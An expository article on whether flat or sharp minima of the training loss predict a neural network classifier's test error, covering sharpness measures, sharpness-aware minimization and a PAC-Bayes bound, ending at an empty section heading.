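# Flat and Sharp Minima as Predictors of a Classifier's Test Error

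## Classifiers, test error and the idea of a flat minimum

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until a measure of its error on a set of examples is low. Training ends at or close to a minimum of that measure. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the error, and sharp if the same changes raise it a lot. Researchers have suspected since the 1990s that networks at flat minima make fewer mistakes on new data, and some training methods now deliberately search for flat minima. The idea is still unsettled. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call it a "widely discussed heuristic" and describe its relation to performance on new data as "subtle".

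### Training error and test error

A classifier takes an input and returns a label. A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes (airplanes, cats, ships and so on). Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000 for testing. A neural network classifier computes ten scores for each photograph, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The zero-one loss on an example is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The training error is the average of this loss over the n training examples.

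Test error is the average of the same loss over new examples, and it is meaningful only if those examples resemble the old ones. Learning theory formalizes this by assuming that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. The test error is then the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example from that distribution, and we can estimate it using the held-back photographs. The generalization gap is test error minus training error, or test loss minus training loss when another loss is used.

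Training usually minimizes a smooth surrogate for the zero-one loss, most often cross-entropy. The zero-one loss itself is unsuitable because a slight change to one weight usually changes no prediction, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. With cross-entropy, the network's scores are converted to probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

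The surrogate loss can change while the zero-one loss stays the same. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out that dividing all the weights by the same number changes the cross-entropy of the networks they study but not the zero-one loss. They also note that once a network labels every training example correctly, its cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, and reaches zero only when they are infinite. So a "minimum" in this literature is often just a point of low loss where training stopped. Flatness is normally a property of the surrogate, while test error is an average of the zero-one loss.

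### Why training error is not enough

For a single classifier chosen in advance, training error would estimate test error very well. With 50,000 independent examples, the two would almost certainly be within one percentage point of each other. But training chooses a classifier from an enormous family after seeing the examples, and it chooses one that does well on exactly those examples.

Classical learning theory deals with this by bounding the gap between training and test error for the whole family of classifiers at once. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the reasoning in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. A family has low capacity if its members cannot fit arbitrary data. If its capacity is low relative to the number of examples, then with high probability every member, including whichever one training selects, has a training error close to its test error.

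Neural networks have enough capacity to fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception architecture with 1,649,402 weights, fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels across 1,000 categories.

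The result limits any upper bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. Such a bound must also hold for the random-label problem, where the gap is about 90 percentage points, so it cannot be lower than that. It is still correct for the network trained on true labels, but it is too loose to be useful because that network's gap is about 14 points.

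Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line, n to position the bends of a piecewise linear curve through the labels, and n to set the changes of slope. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of Inception's 1.6 million.

A network with more weights than examples can thus have many settings of the weights with zero training error. Some of these do well on new data and others do very badly, so predicting test error requires some other property of the trained network. As a sensible first check on any candidate property, Neyshabur and colleagues propose that its value should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for networks trained on random ones.

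Two older candidates for predicting test error are the weight norm and the margin. A weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, for example as the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a large margin means a clear-cut prediction. Neither is informative alone, because scaling up the weights inflates both without changing any predicted label. Sharpness is a newer candidate.

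### Flat and sharp

The training loss of a model with a single weight can be plotted as a curve, with the weight on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. The curve might have two valleys with equally low floors, one broad and one narrow. The slope is zero at both floors, but the second derivative, or curvature, is larger in the narrow valley. If the curvature is 1 in the broad valley and 100 in the narrow one, moving the weight by 0.1 from the floor raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 in the broad valley and by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the narrow one.

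With many weights, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, called the Hessian and written H, does the job of the single second derivative. If w is a minimum and v a small change to the weights,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A step of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr², so the loss rises fastest along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

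Real minima are usually steep in some directions and flat in others. Huang and Deng report that trained networks typically have a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many near zero. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, found that even around the minima they classed as sharp, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat elsewhere. Ranking two minima requires reducing this to one number, and there are several ways to do it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that all give nearly the same error. Later authors have used the eigenvalues, or the largest rise in loss within some distance. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out that flatness has no single definition.

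### The shifted-loss picture

One reason to expect flat minima to do better on test data is that training loss and test loss average the same function over different samples, so their graphs should be similar but not identical. Suppose the test curve is the training curve shifted slightly to one side. Training then stops slightly away from the minimum of the test curve. This hardly matters if the minimum is flat, but if it is sharp, the test loss is noticeably higher than its lowest value.

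Keskar and colleagues drew this sketch, and people still use it. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on an optimization method, states it mathematically. If the test loss at the minimum w equals the training loss at a shifted point w + v, the expansion above gives a gap between test and training loss of at most ½ λ_max‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of the shift. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss with the same curvature.

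Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, need less. They assume only that each training minimum has a minimum of the test loss nearby. Call the step from the one to the other s, and let C be the Hessian of the test loss at its own minimum. Then

test loss at the training minimum ≈ test loss at the test minimum + ½ sᵀCs.

Only the curvature along s matters, but nobody knows s during training, so the advice is to find a minimum that is flat in every direction. Bradley and colleagues tested the formula on VGG16, an image-classification network, by varying the amount of noise in training. Its predictions tracked the measured test loss, and the curvature term contributed more than the loss at the test minimum did.

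How the shift s depends on sharpness is still an open question. In one dimension, with curvature c, the extra loss is ½cs². The slope of the test loss at the training minimum has size g = cs, so the extra loss is also g²/(2c). A sharper minimum therefore has a larger extra loss if the shift is held fixed, but a smaller one if the slope is held fixed. Which assumption is closer to the truth is an empirical question. In the VGG16 runs, noisier training gave flatter minima with larger shifts, while in ResNet10 the shifts got smaller. The curvature term fell in both networks, which favours the usual view that flatter minima generalise better, but no theorem guarantees the same result in other networks.

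The loss at the minimum matters as well as the flatness around it. In the VGG16 runs, the flatter minima had higher training and test loss, a drawback that the sketch leaves out. The whole argument also concerns the surrogate loss, and cross-entropy can rise without changing any predicted label.

### The description-length argument

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had a different reason, based on information theory, for preferring flat minima. They draw a box around the trained weights, with one dimension per weight, such that every network inside it computes nearly the same outputs. The box is larger at a flat minimum, so the weights can be specified with fewer digits than at a sharp one.

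They count the bits needed to specify the weights. Suppose a weight must lie between −1 and 1. A sender halves that interval, writes one bit for the half that contains the weight, and keeps halving until the interval fits inside the box. A tolerance of ±¼ takes about 2 bits and a tolerance of ±1/1000 about 10. The total number of bits for all the weights is, apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the volume of the box. The principle of minimum description length holds that models with shorter descriptions generalize better, so it favours the flat minimum.

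There is a real theorem in this neighbourhood. Fix a code for networks before seeing any data, with no codeword the beginning of another. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network with a codeword of b bits has

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among the networks, and a network with a b-bit codeword gets δ × 2⁻ᵇ. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network that fits random labels. Reproducing 50,000 random ten-way labels takes about 166,000 bits on average, because the labels contain that much information, and with 50,000 examples the square root in the bound exceeds 1 at about 144,000 bits.

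A minimum must be much flatter than the everyday sense of the word suggests for this bound to be informative. The 144,000 bits come to less than a tenth of a bit per weight in Inception, while even the generous tolerance of ±¼ requires 2 bits per weight.

A subtler difficulty is that the code must be fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that description length depends on the encoding, and that one can always replace an encoding that gives a model a short description with one that gives it a long description. The theorem holds for any code fixed in advance, but it takes a further assumption about the data to conclude that networks fitting real data get short codewords under a given code. The halving scheme involves such a choice of code, because the number of bits depends on the tolerance relative to the starting interval. If the weights range over an interval twice as long,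 a box twice as wide takes the same number of bits. Flatness therefore matters only relative to the scale of the weights, which is one reason Neyshabur and colleagues hold that sharpness cannot ensure generalization by itself and must be combined with a weight norm.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper explicitly assumes, among other things, an appropriate prior belief about which functions are likely to be the target, and noise that averages zero and is more often small than large. Their earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, assumes that good solutions for the full data do not sit at sharp peaks, which is a fair part of what one would like to prove. Both papers use squared error, so a claim about the zero-one loss would need a further argument.

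### Three claims in one slogan

"Flat minima generalize" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one reading often gets quoted in support of another.

The weakest reading is that, in some collection of trained networks, the sharper ones have higher test error. Keskar and colleagues reported this correlation for networks trained with large and small batches of data. But it may not hold in a different collection. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on small and large parts of the same dataset, measuring how far each network's weights could move before the loss on the small part passed a threshold. The networks trained on more data were at sharper minima of that loss and had much better test accuracy.

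A second reading is that sharpness bounds test error. An upper bound is a computable number that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the test error does not exceed. Here that number grows with sharpness. The bound is vacuous if the number is 1 or more, since no error rate exceeds 1. A true bound can still rank networks wrongly. If the bound is 0.4 for a flat network and 0.9 for a sharp one, the actual test errors may be 0.3 and 0.05. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most of the known bounds into two kinds. PAC-Bayes bounds, in their usual form, apply to networks whose weights carry random noise. Minima-stability bounds apply to every minimum flatter than some threshold, and exist only for a few simple settings such as two-layer networks. For the learning problem that the paper studies, any bound of this second kind becomes vacuous once the threshold is loose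 enough.

The strongest reading, and the one that matters for training networks, is that lowering sharpness lowers test error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber offered early evidence from a small task with noisy labels, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten networks trained to find flat minima ended at most 0.25 points above it. But their method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so flatness was not the only thing that changed.

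Theory does not support the idea that flat minima lead to lower test error as a general rule. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that an algorithm can converge to a flat minimum and still do badly on new data, even in convex problems, which are among the best-behaved. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that standard methods for improving generalization often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test performance. One of these methods was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima. Where SAM improved test performance but led to a sharper minimum, lower sharpness at the end of training cannot explain the improvement.

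## How sharpness is measured

Researchers measure sharpness by moving the trained weights and recording how much the training loss rises. They differ on how far and in which directions to move the weights, and on whether to record the largest rise or the average. These choices matter because two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of minima in opposite orders. In the formulas, w is the trained weights, p is the number of weights, v is a change to them, and L is the training loss, normally cross-entropy.

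### The largest rise

Keskar and colleagues let each weight wᵢ move up or down by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), where ε is a small number. The permitted changes form a box around the trained weights. Its sides are longer for larger weights, and the added 1 leaves some room for weights close to zero. Their sharpness is

100 × [max L(w + v) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)],

where the maximum runs over all v in the box. Since L(w) is close to zero after training, this is roughly the largest rise in the loss multiplied by 100.

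"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" reports the sharpness of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.001, sharpness averaged 28.58 after training on batches of 256 images and 707.23 after training on batches that each held a tenth of the training set. A value of 707 means that the loss rose by at least 7, whereas a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of only 2.3. The loss can rise this much even though each weight moves by only about 0.001, because the small moves add up. If a million weights each move by 0.001, the total distance is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1.

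A single direction in which the loss rises steeply can produce a large maximum, and the search for the maximum is only approximate. Keskar and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, restricting the search to random 100-dimensional subspaces. The two values fell to 2.18 and 137.25, but the ratio between them grew.

Many later papers use a ball instead of a box. Worst-case sharpness at radius ρ is

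max L(w + v) − L(w), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) based SAM on the highest loss within a ball of radius ρ around the weights. SAM searches for weights at which this loss is low, and they found ρ = 0.05 to be a solid default.

### The average rise, curvature and volume

Expected sharpness replaces the worst move with a random one. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, and average the rise in the loss over many draws:

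E[L(w + v)] − L(w), with v drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Neyshabur and colleagues take this version of sharpness from PAC-Bayes theory, where it is one term in a bound on the network's test error when fresh noise is added to its weights for each prediction.

Two other common measures are the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the trace of the Hessian H. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Neither measure involves a distance, because both describe the loss in the limit of very small changes to the weights.

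The last measure is the volume of the low-loss region, the connected set of weights around w where the loss stays within ε of L(w). This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea of a flat minimum. If the loss is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid. It extends √(2ε/λ) either way along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, so its volume is proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂⋯λₚ) = 1/√(det H). If any eigenvalue is zero, the region is infinitely long in that direction and its volume is infinite.

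Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) derive the determinant in a similar way in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*. They integrate exp(−½vᵀHv) over all v, which gives (2π)^(p/2)/√det H. This is a soft version of the volume, in which points count for less as the loss rises. The integral is infinite when H has a zero eigenvalue, so they multiply only the non-zero eigenvalues.

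### Why the finite measures reduce to curvature

At points that are not exactly minima, the second-order expansion of the loss has an extra term for the slope:

L(w + v) − L(w) ≈ gᵀv + ½vᵀHv,

where g is the gradient, which is zero at a minimum. There, if a₁, …, aₚ are the coordinates of v along the perpendicular eigenvectors of H, the rise becomes

½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λₚaₚ²).

For worst-case sharpness, the squares of the coordinates add up to at most ρ². The loss rises most when the perturbation has length ρ and lies entirely along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ²λ_max. With Gaussian noise, each aᵢ² averages σ², because the noise has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes. Expected sharpness is therefore about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship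 between Sharpness and Generalization*, prove both relations for perturbations scaled to the size of each weight, with an error of order ρ³.

Keskar and colleagues' measurements give a rough check on where this approximation holds. If it holds, halving ε should divide the rise in loss by about four. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on small batches, the measured rise fell from 28.58 to 7.08, a factor of 4.0. For the one trained on large batches, it fell from 707.23 to 227.31, a factor of 3.1. The approximate search could explain some of the difference, but a loss that has risen by 7 is probably well outside the range where a quadratic approximation is accurate.

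Trained networks also rarely sit exactly at a minimum, so the gradient g is usually not zero. Its contribution to expected sharpness cancels because v and −v are equally likely. In worst-case sharpness, it adds a term ρ‖g‖, which is larger than the curvature term whenever ρ is below 2‖g‖/λ_max. If the gradient has length 0.01 and λ_max is 4, worst-case sharpness mostly measures slope at radii below 0.005.

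The trace has a different weakness away from a minimum, where positive and negative curvature can cancel. Tahmasebi and colleagues give the example L = ½(x₁² − x₂²), which curves upward in one direction and downward in the other. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the trace is zero everywhere even though the surface is not flat.

### Two minima that swap places

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and two minima with equal training loss. At minimum A, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 4 and 999 of zero. At minimum B, all 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.02. With ρ = σ = 0.1, the measures have the following values.

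| Measure | Formula at a minimum | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λ_max | 4 | 0.02 |
| Trace | λ₁ + … + λₚ | 4 | 20 |
| Worst-case sharpness | ½ρ²λ_max | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Expected sharpness | ½σ² × trace | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Minimum A is 200 times sharper than minimum B by worst-case sharpness, but B is five times sharper than A by expected sharpness. These ratios are exact if the loss is quadratic.

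The average rise at B is larger than the worst-case rise because the two measures use moves of different lengths. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each of 1,000 weights has a typical length of 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2, far outside the ball of radius 0.1. Rescaling each noise vector to length ρ makes the average rise ½ρ² times the trace divided by p, which is 0.00002 at A and 0.0001 at B. This average cannot exceed the worst case, and B is still sharper than A on average.

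The direction of the shift between training and test loss helps show which ranking is relevant. If the test minimum lies 0.1 away from the training minimum in a random direction, A is better, because the shift will almost always be nearly perpendicular to A's one steep direction. If the shift tends to lie along that direction, B is much better. Neither λ_max nor the trace gives any information about the shift's direction.

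A is far flatter than B when flatness is measured by the volume of the low-loss region around each minimum. Suppose each weight can move by at most 1 in either direction, and a point counts as low-loss if the loss has risen by less than 0.02. Around A, the one steep coordinate must stay within 0.1 of the minimum while the other 999 are free, so the low-loss region fills a tenth of the cube of allowed weights. Around B, the region is a ball of radius √2, which in 1,000 dimensions fills about one part in 10¹⁰³⁶ of the cube. By the counting in the description-length argument, specifying the weights to that tolerance would take about 3.3 bits at A and 3,440 bits at B.

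But the product of the non-zero eigenvalues is 4 at A and about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹ at B, which makes B look flatter. Multiplying the loss by 100 changes the products to 400 and 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes A look flatter again. So this version of the determinant is unreliable for comparing minima with different numbers of non-zero eigenvalues.

### Sharpness of the zero-one loss

As the weights change, the training error stays constant until a training example switches between correctly and incorrectly classified, and then it jumps by 1/n. Its gradient and Hessian are therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ_max and its trace are zero for networks with low and high test error alike.

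Measuring the error after finite changes to the weights can detect sharpness that a second derivative misses. Suppose a training example gets the wrong label once a certain weight falls by more than 0.3, and no other weight affects it. The worst-case sharpness on this example is 0 for any radius below 0.3 and 1 for any radius above. Under Gaussian noise, the chance of a wrong label is 16% at σ = 0.3, about 0.13% at σ = 0.1, and less than 10⁻²³ at σ = 0.03. As σ shrinks, this chance falls much faster than σ², so the second derivative of the error is zero.

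So the box measure, the ball and Gaussian noise all carry over to zero-one loss, and so does the volume of the region where the training error stays below a threshold. The Hessian measures do not. (The λ-sharpness that appears in some bounds for zero-one loss is a quantity for repeated training runs, not an eigenvalue.)

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) measured sharpness in a large comparison of trained networks. They found the largest noise level σ at which the average training error stays at or below 10%, and took 1/σ² as the sharpness. They did the same for the largest box around the weights in which the worst training error stays within the same limit. They searched by bisection, estimating the error at each σ from several draws of noise and then trying a smaller or larger value. This requires the error to rise steadily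 with σ, which they report was true of almost all their networks.

Cross-entropy sets an upper limit on the training error. If the network predicts the wrong label, the correct class has a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The training error is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69, with or without noise. If minimum A has a training loss of 0.01 and an expected sharpness of 0.02, its average loss under noise is 0.03, so its average training error under noise is at most 0.03/0.69, or about 4.3%. A low training error does not limit the cross-entropy in the same way, because cross-entropy can rise a great deal without any predicted label changing. The curvature of the cross-entropy also shrinks as a network grows more confident.

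### Computing sharpness on a large network

Finding the worst point in a ball exactly is out of the question when the ball has millions of dimensions. Foret and colleagues use a shortcut. For small moves the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so they take a single step of length ρ in that direction:

v = ρg/‖g‖.

SAM then computes the gradient at w + v and uses it to update the original weights w, so each update takes two gradient computations instead of one. Because v depends on w, the gradient of the worst-case loss has an additional term. Foret and colleagues leave this term out to save time, and in an initial experiment, including it made the results worse.

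Approximating sharpness with a single gradient step changes the objective. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, study the loss after one such step. They prove that, for small ρ, minimizing this loss favours minima where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is low, which is not the usual meaning of flat. Near a set of minima, there are points where the gradient lies along the direction of lowest non-zero curvature, and a step from there raises the loss very little. SAM still lowers the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, when it computes each gradient on the whole training set, because late in training its gradient aligns with the direction of highest curvature. The theorem assumes small steps and a connected, smooth set of minima.

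A single gradient step, as used in training, is a crude way to measure sharpness. Keskar and colleagues ran 10 iterations of a standard optimizer, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps of Auto-PGD, a method that sets its own step sizes, were typically enough. Any such search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a weak search can make a sharp minimum look flat. For zero-one loss, Jiang and colleagues run gradient ascent on the cross-entropy instead and then count the errors. Because the cross-entropy gradient is very weak in a fully trained network, they first add a little random noise to the weights to help the search start.

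Estimating expected sharpness requires no search, only repeated evaluations of the loss with different noise. The number of evaluations needed depends on the Hessian. At minimum B, the loss curves equally in 1,000 directions, so a single draw of the noise gives the average increase in loss to within about 5%. At minimum A, the increase depends on only one coordinate, and the standard deviation of a single-draw estimate is 1.4 times the average, so 100 draws still leave an error of about 14%.

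The Hessian H is too large to write out in full. For the small Inception network that fitted random labels, it would have about 2.7 trillion entries. But one can compute the product Hu for any vector u without forming H, because Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along u. This takes about as long as a few gradient computations.

Products like this are enough to estimate both Hessian measures. For λ_max, a random vector is multiplied by H repeatedly and rescaled each time. The component along the direction of highest curvature grows fastest and eventually dominates, and its growth factor per step is λ_max. The Lanczos algorithm needs fewer products because it uses all the intermediate vectors. Foret and colleagues used it to estimate λ_max for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and got about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

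Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of H by filling a vector u with random entries of +1 and −1, computing uᵀHu, and averaging the result over many draws of u. Each uᵀHu is the sum of Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over all i and j. The diagonal terms always contribute Hᵢᵢ, since uᵢ² = 1, while the other terms average to zero.

These estimates are accurate, but they only describe the immediate neighbourhood of w. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compared them with finite versions of the same quantities. To compute the finite trace, they added noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ| to each weight wᵢ and divided the average rise in the loss by σ². They set σ as high as 0.5, at which typical noise is half the size of the weight. In each set of networks, they looked at pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a smaller weight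 norm than the other, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss.

For VGG13 networks without batch normalization (layers that standardize the signals inside a network), this happened in 61.0% of pairs with the trace and 59.0% with λ_max. With the finite versions, it happened in 3.0% and 5.6%. So the size of the perturbation mattered much more than the choice between trace and λ_max. Most of their experiments showed this pattern, but for WideResNet networks without batch normalization, the finite versions still got 40% or more of such pairs wrong.

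### m-sharpness

The definitions so far use the loss on the whole training set. SAM in practice works on small batches, and often splits each batch across several processors that each find their own worst-case step. Foret and colleagues call the corresponding measure m-sharpness. Split the training set into groups of m examples, find the worst move v separately for each group, and average the rises:

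m-sharpness = average over groups S of [max L_S(w + v) − L_S(w)], with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where L_S is the loss on group S alone. If m is the size of the whole training set, this is ordinary worst-case sharpness. Smaller groups can only raise it, because each group gets the move that hurts it most, while in the ordinary version one move has to do for every example.

Suppose a model has two weights and two training examples, and let a₁ and a₂ be the distances of the weights from their values at the minimum. If the first example has loss 2a₁² and the second 2a₂², the average loss is a₁² + a₂², which rises by 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 in any direction. When each example is perturbed separately, its loss can rise by 0.02 at the same distance, so 1-sharpness is twice the sharpness of the average loss.

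When a network with a single output fits every training example exactly under squared loss, the Hessian of each example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its λ_max equals its trace. Sharpness with m = 1, or 1-sharpness, averages over the examples, so it is about ½ρ² times the trace of the full Hessian. If minima A and B belonged to such a network, their 1-sharpness would be 0.02 and 0.1, so B would be sharper by this measure, while A is sharper by ordinary worst-case sharpness. This fits a second theorem by Wen and colleagues, which shows that SAM with a batch size of 1 lowers the trace, while SAM on the full training set lowers λ_max.

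In practice, small groups seem to work better. Foret and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with SAM at various values of m, and smaller values tended to give lower test error. m-sharpness also tracked the generalization gap more closely as m decreased. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) calls a small m essential to SAM's improvement. Researchers who only measure sharpness now often compute it over small groups too. Andriushchenko and colleagues use groups of 256, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) takes one SAM-style step per batch and averages the results.

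When sharpness is measured on small groups of examples, it can depend on the slope of the loss even at a minimum. The group gradients cancel out at a minimum of the full loss, but each can be far from zero unless the network fits every example almost perfectly. In that case, m-sharpness includes a term of about the radius ρ times the average length of the group gradients. At small radii this term is larger than the curvature term, so m-sharpness mostly reflects how much the gradients differ between groups.

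## The PAC-Bayes bound, in which sharpness controls test error

Expected sharpness, the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise is added to the weights, is one term of a proved upper bound on test error. The bound generalizes the description-length theorem, in which a network's penalty grows with the number of bits in its codeword. That theorem applies only to networks that can be listed, and real-valued weights have too many settings to list. In PAC-Bayes theory, which Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester began in the late 1990s, the penalty applies to a region of weights instead of a single point. A flat minimum lies in a large region of weights that all do well on the training set, so its penalty is lower.

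### The prior, the posterior and the charge

The prior P is a probability distribution over weights, chosen before seeing any training data. The posterior Q is another distribution over weights, and it may depend on the data in any way. (The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from Bayes' rule.) The bound applies to a classifier that draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Its test error is the average test error of networks drawn from Q. If Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, each draw has the form w + v, where v is random noise, and the classifier is called the perturbed classifier.

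The charge is the KL divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = average, over u drawn from Q, of ln(Q(u)/P(u)),

where Q(u) and P(u) are the probabilities, or densities, that the two distributions give to the weights u. It is zero if Q and P are the same, and infinite if Q allows networks that P rules out.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,024 networks. A posterior that always picks one of them has a KL divergence of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9, which is 10 bits. If 256 of the networks do equally well on the training data, a posterior spread evenly over them has a KL divergence of ln 4 ≈ 1.4, or 2 bits.

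### McAllester's bound and its proof

Let R(u) be the test error of the network with weights u, and r(u) its error on n independent training examples. McAllester's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, for every posterior Q at once:

E_Q[R(u)] ≤ E_Q[r(u)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q, and δ is the probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. McAllester's theorem has slightly larger logarithmic terms. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) compares them with those of later versions. The constants here follow from a sharper inequality, which *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) proves for n ≥ 8.

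The proof starts with a change of measure, which turns an average over Q into an average over P. For any function f of the weights,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[eᶠ].

Multiplying by P/Q turns E_P[eᶠ] into an average over Q, which shows that it is at least E_Q[exp(f − ln(Q/P))]. The exponential function is convex, so this is at least exp(E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P)), and taking logarithms gives the inequality. The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound uses it with f(u) = 2n(R(u) − r(u))².

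For a single network u that does not depend on the data, the training error r(u) is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean R(u), so r(u) and R(u) typically differ by about 1/(2√n) or less. The average of f(u) over training sets is therefore at most ½, and large values of f are rare enough that the average of exp(f(u)) is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data either, one can swap the order of averaging over networks and training sets, so the average of E_P[eᶠ] over training sets is also at most 2√n.

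Markov's inequality finishes the argument. A positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so E_P[eᶠ] is at most 2√n/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. On those sets the change of measure gives

E_Q[2n(R(u) − r(u))²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

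The proof needs a probabilistic argument for only one number, E_P[eᶠ]. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) identifies the key observation as the fact that the change of measure deterministically relates all posteriors to a single prior. The learner can therefore look at the data, try any number of posteriors and keep the best one, and the bound still holds with the KL divergence as the only penalty for the search.

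The proof assumes nothing about the loss except that it lies between 0 and 1. McAllester's bound therefore applies directly to the zero-one loss, which is not smooth, and so bounds the test error without a surrogate loss.

### How sharpness enters

Now let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let P be the same Gaussian centred at zero. For u = w + v,

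ln(Q(u)/P(u)) = (‖w + v‖² − ‖v‖²)/2σ² = (‖w‖² + 2w·v)/2σ².

The term w·v averages to zero, so KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²). This expression does not explicitly depend on the number of weights, even though the networks have millions of them.

The number of weights, p, drops out only because P and Q have the same σ. If the prior has standard deviation σ and the posterior s, Alquier gives an extra term of (p/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1). When s is half of σ, this term is about 0.32 per weight, or roughly 525,000 for the Inception network with 1.6 million weights. With 50,000 examples, the bound is then about 2.3, which is vacuous.

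With equal standard deviations, adding and subtracting the training error of the unperturbed network gives

E[R(w + v)] ≤ r(w) + (E[r(w + v)] − r(w)) + √( (‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

The first term is the training error and the second is expected sharpness, measured in zero-one loss. The third, the norm term, is of order √(‖w‖²/(2σ²n)). Neyshabur and colleagues wrote the bound in this form in 2017, with looser constants.

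### Choosing the noise level

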